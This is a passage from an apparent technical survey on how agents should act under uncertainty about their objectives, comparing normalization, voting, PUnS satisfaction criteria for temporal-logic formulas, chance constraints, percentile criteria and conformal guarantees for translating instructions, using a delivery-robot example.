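| Mean difference | Average gap between two options | 5.5, 3.7, 16.3 |

The expected-value rule sends the robot along the edge after any of the six methods is applied, whether or not someone first multiplied C by 0.1. The article tentatively favours variance, on the grounds that it best captures the idea of giving every theory an equal say.

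But giving each objective equal influence is a substantive assumption. If every value under C were a thousand times larger, the robot would still drive along the edge, because normalization would cancel the factor of a thousand. This is reasonable if the scale of C's values is arbitrary, but dangerous if they are large because the mosaic is irreplaceable.

The calculation above normalizes within a single decision, and the article gives another reason to avoid this. The divisors change whenever the available options change, so the agent can end up choosing P over Q, Q over R, and R over P. The article recommends normalizing across all the decisions the agent might face, which also lets an objective count for more in some decisions than in others. If the robot seldom meets red tiles, C's average spread over many trips is small, so its penalty in the lobby stays large after normalization. The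 designer then has to estimate how often each kind of decision will come up.

### Letting objectives vote

Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting applies this broader normalization to an agent that acts over many steps. It subtracts each theory's average value at the current state, divides by a measure of the theory's spread across the states the agent encounters, and adds up the results weighted by credence. In their trolley worlds, it took account of how many people were in danger and found compromises. But when they added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 to the utilitarian theory and −10 to the deontological one, the agent often stopped diverting the trolley. Although neither theory favored doomsday, its availability increased the utilitarian theory's spread so much that normalization left little difference between that theory's values for the other two actions. Minimax regret has a similar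 weakness, as the racing robot example showed.

Their other method, Nash voting, avoided this in their test. It trains a separate voter for each theory, gives all the voters the same budget, and weights their votes by credence. With only one decision to make, each voter spends its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence wins even if little is at stake under it. In the lobby, A would hold 60% of the votes, so the robot would take the shortcut. In a three-option trolley problem, the method chose the compromise only when the researchers trained the voters without telling them which opponent they faced. These experiments illustrate the methods' properties but are weak evidence of their reliability, since each variant had one training run in a tiny world.

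Alamdari and colleagues use only each objective's ranking of policies, not its numerical values. Under the Borda count, a plan earns a point for every plan ranked below it. Weighting the points by probability gives the edge 2.2, the shortcut 2.1, the detour 1.4 and waiting 0.3. Shifting or rescaling an objective cannot change this result, but the count treats the 20-point drop from the edge to the shortcut under C the same as the 2-point drop from waiting to the detour. A real agent has too many policies to rank one by one, so they measure the share of the space of state-action frequencies that each voter considers worse than a given policy. They also adapt a veto rule, under which a given share of the voters can block about the same share of the policies. If probabilities stood in for voters, C could block roughly the worst tenth of the robot's policies.

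A strict order of priority also avoids comparing scales. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories and puts any concern of a higher-ranked theory ahead of all concerns of lower-ranked ones. If C ranked first, the robot would wait, no matter how much it gave up under A and B. Comparing theories of equal rank still requires another method.

### Should an improbable objective be able to decide?

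Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, object that the expected-value rule can let an improbable theory with extreme scores determine the choice, which they call fanaticism. Most research on risk-averse planning objects to the rule for almost the opposite reason. In their example, a firefighting robot has a credence of 0.99 in a theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 0.01 in one that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the robot goes right, against the theory it considers 99 times as probable. They also argue that normalization does not solve the problem, because some theories really do hold that more is at stake. They propose ranking actions by a trimmed mean, which drops extreme evaluations, or by the weighted median, which they proved is never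 fanatical in their sense.

The median would be a poor rule for the delivery robot. It gives the shortcut 10, the edge 8 and the detour 5, so the robot would drive over the tiles. The disagreement depends on what the probabilities mean. Szabo and colleagues use credence for the share of a society that endorses a theory, and letting 1% of people overrule the rest is undemocratic. The robot's 0.1 for C is a degree of belief about what one owner wants. If C is true, the owner loses the mosaic regardless of how many other hypotheses the robot considered.

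*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) lets the weight of a theory depend on the action, for example by trusting a utilitarian forecast less where the robot has no time to check it. Szabo and Modgil show that a broad class of aggregation rules can then choose an action even though every theory prefers another. Suppose one theory scores two actions 10 and 9, and a second scores them 2 and 1. If the weights for each action sum to 1, and the first theory has a weight of 0.1 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, the totals are 2.8 and 5, so the expected-value rule chooses the second action. Szabo and Modgil see this as a form of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a fault. But action-dependent weights also make the expected-value rule sensitive to where a theory puts its zero point. Subtracting 10 from both of the first theory's scores changes the totals to 1.8 and 0, which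 reverses the choice.

Ecoffet and Lehman mention getting a common scale from people as an alternative to all these methods. This is more promising for a delivery robot than for rival theories of ethics, because the robot's candidate objectives may share something measurable. If each minute of delay lowers the score by one point under A, B and C, then −30 means that the owner would accept a half-hour delay to keep the robot off the mosaic, and the owner can say whether that is right. The method fails if some candidate objective gives no weight to delay, or if the owner considers no length of delay equivalent to crossing the mosaic.

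## What does it mean to satisfy a belief over temporal logic formulas?

When the candidate objectives are temporal logic formulas, a planner can score every formula the same way, with +1 if a trajectory satisfies it and −1 if the trajectory violates it. This seems to remove the problem of zero points and scales. But a trajectory can satisfy some candidates and violate others, and logic does not define whether such a trajectory satisfies the posterior as a whole.

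The delivery robot's three objectives can be rewritten as formulas. A formula can't make red tiles "mildly bad", so in this version objective B forbids only the middle of the patch:

- A (probability 0.6): F delivered
- B (0.3): F delivered ∧ G ¬middle
- C (0.1): F delivered ∧ G ¬red

The shortcut crosses the middle of the patch, the edge route touches only the outer tiles, the detour touches no red tiles, and waiting never delivers the parcel.

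### Four ways to score a trajectory

Shah and colleagues proposed four criteria in their work on planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS). Let s(ξ, φ) be +1 if trajectory ξ satisfies formula φ and −1 if it does not. The agent then maximizes one of these scores:

- **Most likely:** s(ξ, φ*), where φ* is the most probable formula.
- **Maximum coverage:** Σ s(ξ, φ), summed over every candidate formula regardless of its probability.
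- **Expected satisfaction:** Σ P(φ) s(ξ, φ), which weights each candidate by its probability.
- **Chance-constrained:** the same weighted sum, but only over the most probable formulas. The agent adds formulas in order of probability until their total reaches at least 1 − δ, and drops the rest.

The scores for the delivery robot are:

| Plan | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Expected satisfaction | Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 |
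|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Edge | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Detour | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wait | −1 | −3 | −1 | −0.9 |

The most-likely rule allows any route that delivers the parcel. Maximum coverage and expected satisfaction both require the detour. The chance-constrained rule drops C, so it ranks the edge and the detour equally.

Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, because the agent should satisfy as many experts as it can. They consider expected satisfaction the natural choice for formulas inferred from demonstrations. They suggest the other two rules when a few formulas hold most of the probability and computing power or time is limited. The chance-constrained rule therefore serves partly to save computation, which is a different aim from guaranteeing that the plan satisfies the true formula with probability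 1 − δ.

They call expected satisfaction "minimum regret". It minimizes regret averaged over the posterior, as the expected-value rule does for rewards, but it does not minimize the largest regret. A trajectory that satisfies the true formula with probability p scores 2p − 1, so maximizing the score maximizes the agent's probability of doing an acceptable job.

Satisfaction takes only two values, 1 and −1, so the choice between averaging and guarding against the tail matters much less than it does for rewards. Suppose a plan has a deterministic outcome and violates the true formula with posterior probability v. Its CVaR over the worst 20% of the posterior is 1 − 10v for v up to 0.2, and −1 for any larger v. CVaR therefore never reverses the order in which expected satisfaction ranks two such plans, but it ties them when both have v of at least 0.2. The worst-case rule ties even more plans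 because it gives −1 to every plan that violates any candidate formula, so it can't rank plans at all when none satisfies every candidate.

Expected satisfaction is the counterpart of the expected-value rule, which sent the robot along the edge in the original table. Here the robot takes the detour, and it would do so even if C had a probability of one in a million. The formulas don't include the length of the route, so avoiding the red tiles doesn't lower expected satisfaction, and any nonzero probability of C makes the detour better.

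### Turning the formulas into a planning problem

Ordinary planners need a reward that depends on the current state, but that state does not show the order of past events. Shah and colleagues therefore add a record of what each formula still requires. In a step they call progression, the planner rewrites each formula after every action as the requirement that the rest of the trajectory must meet.

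Their example has two formulas, which *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* restates in terms of setting a table:

- φ₁ (probability 0.3): G ¬fork ∧ F bowl ∧ (¬bowl U plate)
- φ₂ (probability 0.7): G ¬fork ∧ F bowl

Both formulas forbid placing the fork and require placing the bowl. φ₁ also requires the plate to be placed before the bowl. If the robot places the plate first, it meets the "until" requirement, and φ₁ progresses to G ¬fork ∧ F bowl. If it places the bowl first, φ₁ progresses to "false", and no later action can satisfy it.

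Taken alone, φ₁ can be in four states and φ₂ in three. Each formula's states and the transitions between them form an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as events occur. Tracking both formulas means taking the product of their automata, in which each state is a pair. Of the 12 possible pairs, the robot can reach only five:

| On the table | What φ₁ still requires | What φ₂ still requires | Reward |
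|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No fork; bowl, after plate | No fork; bowl | 0 |
| Plate | No fork; bowl | No fork; bowl | 0 |
| Plate, then bowl | No fork | No fork | 1 |
| Bowl without plate | Violated | No fork | 0.4 |
| Fork | Violated | Violated | −1 |

Only the last three states, which are terminal, give a reward. Under expected satisfaction, placing the bowl without the plate earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under maximum coverage it would earn 0, and under the most-likely rule it would earn 1, the same as placing both in order. Some pairs are impossible because φ₁ includes everything in φ₂, so the robot can't satisfy φ₁ while violating φ₂. The compiler avoids such pairs by starting from the initial state and adding only pairs reachable from there.

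The final step combines this automaton with the model of the environment to produce an MDP that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve. Each state of this MDP contains the physical situation and the remaining requirements. Learning is more efficient because the robot's available actions and their effects on objects do not depend on the formulas. When the robot learns what happens if it reaches for a plate, it can update its estimates for every possible set of remaining requirements, including the current one.

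The method accepts only formulas that combine requirements that a finite trajectory can either confirm, such as "eventually place the bowl", or refute, such as "never place the fork". This excludes, for example, an instruction to keep returning to the charger forever. The compiler treats a formula as satisfied once only its "never" requirements remain. The task therefore has to end at that point, because the reward does not account for the robot placing the fork later.

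### Compatible and conflicting formulas

The criteria agree when the strictest formula is also the most probable. Shah and Shah (2019), in *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications*, assign probability 0.8 to visiting three waypoints in a fixed order, 0.15 to visiting all three in any order, and 0.05 to visiting only the first. Any trajectory that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the other two, so satisfying the first is the best choice under every criterion.

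If the loosest formula is the most probable instead, maximum coverage and expected satisfaction still lead the agent to satisfy the strictest one, while the most-likely rule requires only the loosest. As δ rises, the chance-constrained rule drops the strict formulas, moving from the strictest requirement toward the loosest.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on two further cases in a small world with a start square and four corners. One corner, T₀, is a threat, and the other three are waypoints W₀, W₁ and W₂. The agent can head for any corner from anywhere.

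In the first case, every formula forbids T₀ and requires one waypoint: W₀ with probability 0.4, W₁ with probability 0.25, or W₂ with probability 0.35. The agent can satisfy all three by visiting every waypoint. In the second case, this is impossible. Two formulas require W₁ (0.05) or W₀ (0.15) and forbid W₂, while the third (0.8) requires W₂. (The paper prints the first two formulas identically, but its description makes clear that they concern different waypoints.)

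| Criterion | Compatible formulas (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) | Conflicting formulas (0.05, 0.15, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Always visits W₀, and others only incidentally | Visits W₂ |
| Maximum coverage | Visits all three, in any order | Visits W₀ and W₁ but not W₂ |
| Expected satisfaction | Visits all three, in any order | Visits W₂ |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | Always visits W₀ and W₂, but not necessarily W₁ | Visits W₂ |

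In the compatible case, the chance-constrained rule keeps W₀ and W₂, whose probabilities add up to 0.75, and drops W₁. Visiting W₁ as well would raise the probability of success to 1, but the rule does not reward the increase.

In the conflicting case, maximum coverage satisfies two formulas out of three by choosing a trajectory that is wrong with probability 0.8. Like the most-likely rule, it depends on how finely the designer divides the candidates. Suppose the designer splits the third formula into three versions that all require W₂ and differ only in details that the agent can satisfy together. Visiting W₂ then satisfies three formulas out of five, so the agent switches, although its beliefs about W₂ haven't changed. Counting formulas is reasonable if each one represents a person, but not if they are competing explanations of what one person wants. Expected satisfaction avoids the splitting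 problem because the new versions share the original formula's probability.

### The table-setting experiment

Shah and colleagues then tested the criteria on a posterior inferred from real demonstrations. The demonstrations came from *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), for which Shah, Kamath and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. Motion capture tracked eight objects: a large plate, a small plate, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. The three dishes stack, so the large plate has to go down before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The other five objects can go down at any time.

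The inference method strongly favors strict formulas because each additional requirement doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula. With one choice of prior, the most likely formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be set down before the spoon, even though four of the demonstrations had broken that rule.

Shah and colleagues planned with the posterior from 30 demonstrations because it was the most uncertain. It contained 25 formulas, and the true one ranked fourth. On average, the formulas were 85% similar to the true one, where similarity is the number of requirements two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either.

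They simulated the task with a robot that chooses which object to place next and succeeds 80% of the time. The table has 256 possible arrangements, since each of the eight objects is either in place or not. The automaton for all 25 formulas has 3,025 states, so the combined planning problem has 774,400. They trained an agent under each criterion, then ran it 20,000 times in simulation and 20 times on a robotic arm.

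| Criterion | Formulas kept | Automaton states | Simulated runs with violations | Different orders in simulation | Robot runs with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected satisfaction | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 | 0 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 | 0 |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 | 0 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 | 8 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering requirements, and the agent broke that requirement in about half of its runs. Chance would produce that rate if the formula left out only, for example, the rule that the small plate goes before the bowl. The formula would then allow 13,440 orders, half of them valid. An agent choosing uniformly at random among them would produce about 10,400 different orders in 20,000 runs, close to the 10,215 that Shah and colleagues counted.

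The result for δ = 0.3 is more surprising. The rule kept only the three most probable formulas, which didn't include the true one, yet the agent violated the true requirements in only 13 of 20,000 runs. This is probably because each formula is a list of requirements joined by "and", so an agent that satisfies several formulas satisfies every requirement in any of them. Suppose one formula requires the large plate to go down before the other dishes but doesn't specify the order of the rest, and another requires the small plate before the bowl but adds a needless rule about the fork. Neither formula is correct, but any trajectory that satisfies both puts the dishes down in the right order.

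This also explains why keeping more formulas reduced variety. There are 6,720 valid orders for the eight objects. With all 25 formulas, the agent used at most 29% of them, because it also followed coincidental rules from the demonstrations. With three formulas, it used up to 73%. Shah and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between risk and creativity, with computation as a third consideration. The robot runs could not show the difference in variety, because all four agents produced 20 different orders in 20 attempts.

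The large difference in violations is between using one formula and using several. The differences among 3, 5 and 13 violations are less informative because the comparison appears to rest on one trained agent per criterion. The agents also chose actions with a little randomness, which could account for some of the remaining mistakes. The practical case for the chance-constrained rule is stronger because, at δ = 0.1, dropping 21 formulas that together had at most 10% of the probability made the automaton about seven times smaller. The agent made only two more mistakes in 20,000 runs.

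### When strict formulas get in the way

Shah, Kamath and colleagues count an unnecessary ordering rule as harmless because following it does not produce an incorrectly set table. But it can make the robot less useful. If all the forks are in the dishwasher and the robot believes the fork must go before the spoon, it may wait to place the spoon even though nobody minds the spoon going first.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, a follow-up from the same group, criticizes PUnS for this reason. In the example with the plate and the bowl, the planner always places the plate first, although the formula requiring this has a probability of only 0.3. If the other formula is true, this restricts the robot unnecessarily. In the follow-up's simulations, learning from demonstrations alone could also produce a confident posterior that was far from the true formula. The researchers suggest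 that identical demonstrations may have made an overly strict formula look probable, and they address this by having the robot ask about executions it is unsure of.

Ambiguous instructions raise the same issue. Fushimi and colleagues' parser produces the kind of weighted list that PUnS needs. For a command to reach B or C while avoiding A, it assigns probability 0.68 to the reading in which the robot must avoid A only if it goes to C, and 0.32 to the reading in which it must always avoid A. A robot that follows the most likely reading may drive through A on its way to B, for an expected satisfaction of about 0.36. Any trajectory that satisfies the second reading also satisfies the first, so a robot that maximizes expected satisfaction will stay out of A whenever it can.

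The stricter reading would have this effect at almost any probability. In another of their sentences, the robot must reach B and then C while avoiding A. The reading that forbids A throughout has a probability of only 0.01, but a PUnS planner would still follow it if a suitable route existed. This is sensible if A is dangerous and the detour is short. If the route takes much longer, the planner needs a way to account for the extra time, which these criteria don't provide.

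Fushimi and colleagues leave the choice to the user, who can compare the trajectories for each reading. Their method found all 14 readings they had identified by hand in five ambiguous sentences, while ChatGPT found 11 with a fixed prompt. The probabilities are only ratings of parses, so they are a weak basis for deciding how much danger to accept.

### Large automata and incomplete lists

The automaton can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. If each of the 25 table-setting formulas needed 193 states, as the most likely one did, their full product would have about 10⁵⁷ states. The actual automaton had 3,025 because the formulas shared most of their requirements, which ruled out nearly all combinations. Unrelated formulas don't allow this reduction. If each of 20 formulas requires a different errand, the automaton needs more than a million states just to record which errands are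 done.

PUnS also requires a finite list of formulas, written in terms of events the robot can already recognize. The table-setting result shows that the list can work without the true formula, but only if other formulas in it include the true formula's requirements. As with rewards, no criterion can enforce a requirement that every candidate omits.

Much recent research on learning formulas still produces only a single formula. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) deals with recordings that have sensor faults or missing data. For each recording, the method considers a group of similar sequences that might have really happened, and it looks for a minimal formula that fits at least one sequence in every group. This handles uncertainty about what the demonstrator did, but doesn't keep a posterior over what the demonstrator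 wanted.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates an instruction into a single formula and seeks a statistical guarantee that the translation is correct. The guarantee applies to a distribution of translation tasks, so it does not identify which other formulas might fit a particular instruction. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) plans with a probability distribution over how the environment works. The formula is fixed, and the agent maximizes the probability of satisfying it while learning about its surroundings. All three methods could supply parts of a system like PUnS, but none specifies how to act when several formulas remain plausible.

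### When some violations are worse than others

Scoring every violation as −1 ignores how much is at stake, which still matters. Suppose that under A and B the owner wants the parcel within five minutes, and the detour takes six. The detour now satisfies only C, so its expected satisfaction is −0.8, while the edge still scores 0.8. The robot therefore drives along the edge of what may be an irreplaceable mosaic, because a ruined mosaic and a parcel that is one minute late both score −1.

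The score also ignores how often or how badly the robot breaks a rule. Once the robot touches one red tile, it has violated C for good. Driving back and forth over the red tiles after that doesn't lower its score, as long as it still satisfies A and B.

A designer could weight each formula by the harm that violating it would cause, but would then have to put different harms on a common scale, the same difficulty as with rewards. Signal temporal logic offers a graded score called robustness, which measures how far a trajectory is from violating a formula. If a formula requires the robot always to avoid region A, for example, the score can be the robot's smallest distance from A over the trajectory, negative if the robot enters. This score distinguishes a near miss from a wide margin, but it does not measure harm. A robot gets the same score for driving ten centimetres into a flower bed as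 it does for driving that far into a pond.

Another approach ranks outcomes without giving them numbers. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) describes a robot bee that pollinates a garden with limited battery power. The owner most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then at least one other kind of flower. The worst outcome is pollinating nothing, only daisies, or only orchids. Between these are two outcomes that the owner does not rank against each other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two kinds of flower but starting with daisies or orchids.

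Rahmani and Fu's automaton tracks the robot's progress much as the PUnS automaton does, but each state has a rank instead of a reward, and two ranks can be incomparable. Their method learns the goals and their ranking from comparisons between sequences of events. They proved that it recovers the smallest correct automaton if the comparisons are informative enough. But deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits a set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

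*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) shows how to plan with such a ranking when outcomes are uncertain. It converts the ranking into several objectives and looks for a Pareto-optimal policy, which means that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The agent can then treat a ruined mosaic as worse than a late parcel without needing a number for how many times worse. But the planner takes a single ranking as given, and Rahmani and Fu's method learns only one. An agent that is unsure which of several rankings its owner has in mind would still need a rule for choosing among them.

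## What does it mean to satisfy an uncertain objective with a set probability?

A designer who can't say how many minutes of delay the robot should accept to avoid ruining a mosaic may still be able to say how sure it should be of doing what the owner wants. Chance constraints are meant for this situation, but researchers use the term for several rules that can lead to different plans.

The usual form in optimization is the one that Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe: minimize a cost over the solutions that satisfy some uncertain constraints with a given probability close to one. When the candidate objectives are formulas, this gives a strict chance constraint. A plan is admissible only if

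(total probability of the formulas it satisfies) ≥ 1 − δ

and the agent picks the cheapest admissible plan. In the lobby, the shortcut satisfies only A, for a total of 0.6. The edge satisfies A and B, for 0.9, and the detour satisfies all three. At 90%, the robot drives along the edge, because that is the shorter of the two admissible routes. At 95%, it takes the detour.

Unlike expected satisfaction, the strict constraint lets the agent weigh a longer route against an improbable formula. If C had a probability of one in a million, a robot with a strict constraint of 99.99% would drive along the edge instead of taking the detour.

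### When the PUnS rule misses its own target

The chance-constrained rule in planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS) selects the most probable formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − δ, then maximizes weighted satisfaction among those. Shah and colleagues describe δ as the maximum probability of failure. The probability of failure stays within δ if one plan can satisfy every selected formula, but it may exceed δ if those formulas conflict.

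Suppose a robot fetches boxes from a storeroom, and its tray holds either one large box or two small ones. The owner wants the large box with probability 0.40, the small blue box with probability 0.31, or the small green box with probability 0.29. With δ = 0.4, the PUnS rule keeps the large box and the blue box, whose probabilities total 0.71, and drops the green one.

| Plan | Probability of satisfying the owner | PUnS score |
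|---|---|---|
| Bring the large box | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.31 = 0.09 |
| Bring both small boxes | 0.60 | 0.31 − 0.40 = −0.09 |

The robot brings the large box and is wrong with probability 0.6. Under the strict constraint, it would have to bring the small boxes, which satisfy the owner with exactly the required probability of 0.6.

Maximising expected satisfaction over all three formulas also favours the small boxes. When outcomes are certain, this always picks the plan most likely to satisfy the true formula, so a requirement is achievable only if that plan meets the strict constraint. Here no plan achieves 70%, so a designer who asked for it would have to accept a lower probability or give the robot more information. The PUnS rule would still return a plan, without any warning.

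The designer also has to specify how chance outcomes count toward the requirement. Suppose a robot on the edge route has a 5% chance of slipping into the middle of the patch, which violates B. Its overall probability of satisfying the true formula is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.885, so the edge route fails if that probability must be at least 90%. But it passes if the designer only has to be 90% sure that the true formula is one the plan satisfies at least 95% of the time, because A and B together have probability 0.9 and the robot satisfies each at least 95% of the time.

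### Percentiles of a reward

A reward has no built-in line between success and failure, so a chance constraint on rewards needs one. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, let the optimizer set it. The agent chooses a policy π and a floor y together:

maximize y, subject to P(V(π, r) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

Here V(π, r) is the policy's value under reward r, averaged over chance outcomes. The highest y for a policy is its value at risk (VaR), so this percentile criterion maximizes VaR over the posterior. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) lists the floor y as a practical advantage over planning for the average, because it is a high-confidence lower bound on the true return.

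At 90%, the delivery robot again drives along the edge, with a floor of 7 that excludes the −10 under C. At 95%, it can no longer exclude C, so it waits, with a floor of 0. At 60% or below, it takes the shortcut. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, note that a confidence level of 100% gives the worst-case rule. In the lobby, any level above 90% already gives that rule.

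No probability level leads to the detour, although minimax regret and CVaR for the worst 20% both do. The percentile criterion, like the worst-case rule, depends on where each objective's zero point is set, but the strict constraint on formulas does not.

### Why percentiles are hard to optimize

According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Delage and Mannor showed that optimizing a percentile is NP-hard when the uncertainty about rewards can take any form. The hard part is choosing which candidate rewards to ignore. With 200 equally probable rewards and a 90% level, the agent may ignore any 20. Once it has chosen the 20, planning for the worst of the other 180 is an ordinary linear program, but there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose them.

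The search is also difficult because efficient optimizers usually rely on a blend of two acceptable solutions being acceptable, which isn't guaranteed here. Suppose three objectives are equally probable, and a policy is acceptable if it scores at least 5 with probability two-thirds. One policy scores 5, 5 and −20 under the three objectives, and another scores −20, 5 and 5, so both are acceptable. A coin flip between them averages −7.5, 5 and −7.5, which reaches 5 with probability only one-third.

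One way around this is to fix a set of plausible models first, then plan for the worst case within it. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* approximates the percentile this way. If the set has posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, a policy's worst value in it is a valid lower bound on the percentile. The bound may be loose, because every policy is evaluated on the same models, while the exact criterion leaves out the models on which each policy does worst. Another option in the survey, the k-of-N measure, draws N models from the posterior and evaluates a policy on the k worst. This measure is close to CVaR and efficient to optimize.

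The problem is also easy if the posterior over rewards is a bell curve in every direction (a multivariate Gaussian). Write u for the policy's state-action frequencies, r̄ for the mean reward and Σ for the covariance matrix of the rewards. The policy's value then follows a bell curve too, with mean r̄ · u and standard deviation √(uᵀΣu), so its floor is

y = r̄ · u − z √(uᵀΣu)

with z = 1.28 for a 90% level. For levels of 50% and above, maximizing this is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves efficiently.

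Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) point out in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* that the formula doesn't hold for distributions in general. Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, found the multiplier, √((1 − δ)/δ), that makes the floor valid for every distribution with the same mean and covariance. The problem remains a second-order cone program with this multiplier.

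| Confidence level | Multiplier for a bell curve | Multiplier for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9.95 |

In the lobby, the robot may take any of three plans at the same 90% confidence, depending on what it assumes about the shape of the posterior. The edge has a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 5.3, and the detour has a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 2.1. The bell-curve formula gives floors of −0.9 for the edge and 1.6 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. With the multiplier of 3, both floors are negative and the robot waits. Under the exact criterion, it takes the edge.

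For a normal distribution, the choice between VaR and CVaR hardly matters. Both equal the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and maximizing the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is the same as maximizing the value that is met or exceeded with about 96% probability. VaR doesn't account for how bad the outcomes below its percentile are, but this does harm only when the tail is worse than the rest of the distribution suggests, as it is for the red tiles.

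Ruan and colleagues nevertheless prefer VaR, because it is easier to estimate from limited data. They simulated a choice between two actions whose rewards had the same fat-tailed distribution, except that one was shifted upwards. With 1,000 samples of each, comparing VaRs identified the better action more often than comparing CVaRs did, and the gap widened as the tails got fatter. This is a good argument when the samples are measurements that are hard to collect. It is weaker for a posterior over objectives, since an agent can often draw more samples from it by computing for longer.

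They also proved that guarding against errors in an assumed bell curve (or a similarly shaped distribution) is equivalent to using the original distribution at a stricter confidence level. In their experiments, their method, which optimizes a blend of mean and VaR with this protection, outperformed BROIL, which optimizes a blend of mean and CVaR, on average return and on VaR at three levels. Their method optimizes VaR and BROIL doesn't, so only average return is a neutral comparison.

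### Guarantees about translating an instruction

All of these rules assume the posterior is correct. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a guarantee without a posterior. It starts with any score for how doubtful an answer looks, computes that score for the correct answers to a set of calibration examples, and uses the results to set a cutoff. For a new example from the same source, the answers that pass the cutoff include the correct one with at least the chosen probability. A crude score makes the list of passing answers longer, but the guarantee still holds.

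*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025, revised in 2026) uses this to translate instructions into linear temporal logic. A language model, GPT-4o, builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step, the method asks it for the next symbol ten times, discards malformed answers, merges synonyms, and treats the frequency of each remaining answer as its confidence. For "Pick up the red box and place it in storage", the model might propose picking up the red box in three of four valid answers and a green bottle in the fourth. The method keeps every answer whose frequency reaches the cutoff, then proceeds as follows:

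1. If one answer remains, add it to the formula.
2. If several remain, put the same question to a second model, DeepSeek v3, and keep only the answers that both models support.
3. If several still remain, ask the user to choose. If none is correct, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

The cutoff has to work for whole formulas. If each symbol were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a formula of ten symbols would be right only 60% of the time. So for each of 200 calibration instructions, the researchers recorded the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct symbol at any step. For a target of 95%, they set the cutoff so that the correct symbols met it at every step in at least 191 of the 200 instructions.

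They tested the method on robot delivery tasks, with ten rounds of 20 new instructions for each target.

| Target | Success rate | Tasks that needed the user | Tasks that needed the user, without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% |

With 200 tests per row, chance could explain the small shortfalls at 95% and 97%. In a separate test, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer succeeded 87.4% of the time. The second model didn't change the guarantee, but it made the method much less burdensome for the user.

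If a planner always satisfies the formula it receives, these rates are also the rates at which it does what the instruction meant. This resembles a chance constraint, but the probability is an average over instructions. If nine instructions in ten are always interpreted correctly, and the tenth is ambiguous and interpreted correctly half the time, the method meets a 95% target even though it fails on half of the ambiguous instructions. An accurate posterior instead gives probabilities for the particular instruction the planner has received.

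"Correct" also means correct according to whoever labelled the calibration examples. One instruction told the robot to avoid region 5 until it reached street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the robot must reach the street before starting the delivery, or that the order doesn't matter. The researchers chose the second reading and counted the first as an error. If the robot's owner meant the first, a translation counted as correct would give the wrong formula.

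The guarantee also fails to hold when the instructions differ from those used for calibration. The researchers still calibrated the method on delivery tasks but tested it on communication, conversation and exploration tasks. Success fell to 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% for the three targets. At the 95% target, the method asked the user for help in only 3.5% of tasks, although it failed in more than 20%. In most of the failures, the correct symbol was missing from at least one model's answers, so requiring agreement between the models could not recover it.

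### Withholding a doubtful translation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, keep the translator unchanged and score its finished formula to decide whether to accept it. The score combines two checks. In the first, one language model translates the formula back into English, and another judges whether the result matches the instruction. In the second, the translator repeats the translation five times, and the researchers measure how many of the formulas are logically equivalent. Both checks are useful because they catch different errors. When the repeated translations into signal temporal logic agreed, 37.5% of them were still wrong.

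The method then sets the cutoff to accept as many formulas as its risk budget allows. With 600 calibration examples and a budget of 10%, it can accept at most 59 wrong formulas among those examples. The budget limits the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong, measured over all instructions, including those whose translations the method withholds.

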